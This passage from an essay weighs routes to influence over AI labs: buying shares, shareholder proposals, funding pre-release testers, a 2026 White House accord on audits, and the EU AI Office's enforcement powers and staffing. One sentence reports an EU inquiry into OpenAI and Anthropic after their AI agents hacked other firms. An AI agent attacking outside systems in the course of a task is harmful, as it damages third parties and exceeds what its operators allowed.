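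A lab has little reason to listen to someone who bought existing shares from a former employee, since the money went to the employee. At the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading, $30 million would buy roughly 0.002% of the company. A large private purchase might have brought a meeting with the founders before the listing, but it seems unlikely to now.

**Shareholder votes.** A very small stake may be enough to raise a question at an annual meeting, so an investor does not need $30 million to be heard in public. Anthropic has been public for less than three weeks, and its shareholders have not yet had a chance to do this. A modest request, such as publishing more about safety tests, might succeed, as some do at other listed companies. A proposal to delay a profitable model would need votes from people who mostly bought their shares to make money, and the founders could still outvote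 them. Founders also control most of the votes at Meta and at Alphabet, which owns Google.

People can get some of the best information without owning shares. To sell shares to the public, Anthropic had to publish its accounts, its voting rules and the limits on its trust's powers, and anyone can read them.

Outside organisations that test models before release see things that most investors never do, and a lab gains little from them beyond a list of faults to fix. A philanthropist can pay for this work without paying the lab. However, the testers would then have the access, and they might reasonably refuse to share confidential findings with their donor.

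Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They promised to have internal controls, a team to check those controls, an independent board committee to oversee the results, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator. As Gan points out, the accord has no penalties, does not require the companies to publish the results, and sets no limit on speed. A lab can still choose its auditor and release a model that the auditor dislikes.

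Audits may still be valuable. If they led every lab in Gan's model to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, although the labs would also spend more on capabilities. With the same safety share and a common limit on capabilities research, the risk would be about 4%. The accord does not require a particular safety share, so the fall to 54% is closer to an upper limit on the benefit of audits than a forecast.

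The European Union has gone furthest in making access compulsory. Since August 2025, according to the European Commission, companies have had to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and to assess and reduce the risks. The Commission's AI Office has held technical discussions with them about how to do this, and the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain a model for evaluation, order a company to correct a problem, and impose fines. The highest fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe and fine a company just for refusing a request for information, as The Next Web reports.

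These powers are much stronger than any a funder has had. If a company earned revenue at Anthropic's latest quarterly rate for a full year, a fine of 3% of that revenue would be about $2 billion, nearly 70 times Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. The Commission also keeps its access when a director resigns or a new investor arrives.

The European Commission's new powers over AI companies are getting their first serious test. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other firms. Some lawyers doubted that the law covered this, because it exempts research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, and that formal investigations could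 open before the end of the month. So the Commission got answers about dangerous incidents within months of gaining its powers, without owning a share in either company. It is still unknown whether the Commission can make a lab change its practices.

The EU AI Office may not have enough staff to use its powers very often. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the office supervises general-purpose models directly, while other bodies share the rest of the work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030. That could be too late if dangerous AI is only a few years away. The European Union has also postponed its rules for high-risk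 uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement did not change the powers over general-purpose models, but it shows that politicians can delay rules they have already passed.

These arrangements give the public access to labs through officials, but they give a philanthropist no private access. A philanthropist can help those officials by training experts or paying for independent research. The lack of private access should matter little to a funder who wants to lower risk, but it will disappoint one who wants to be present when a lab makes decisions. That disappointment is partly reasonable, because Karnofsky could hear about a plan at OpenAI before anyone had begun to carry it out, whereas testers usually arrive when a model is nearly finished.

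The alternatives are also least effective with the youngest labs. A company with a dozen employees has no public shareholders and no powerful model to test, and the strictest European rules do not apply to it.
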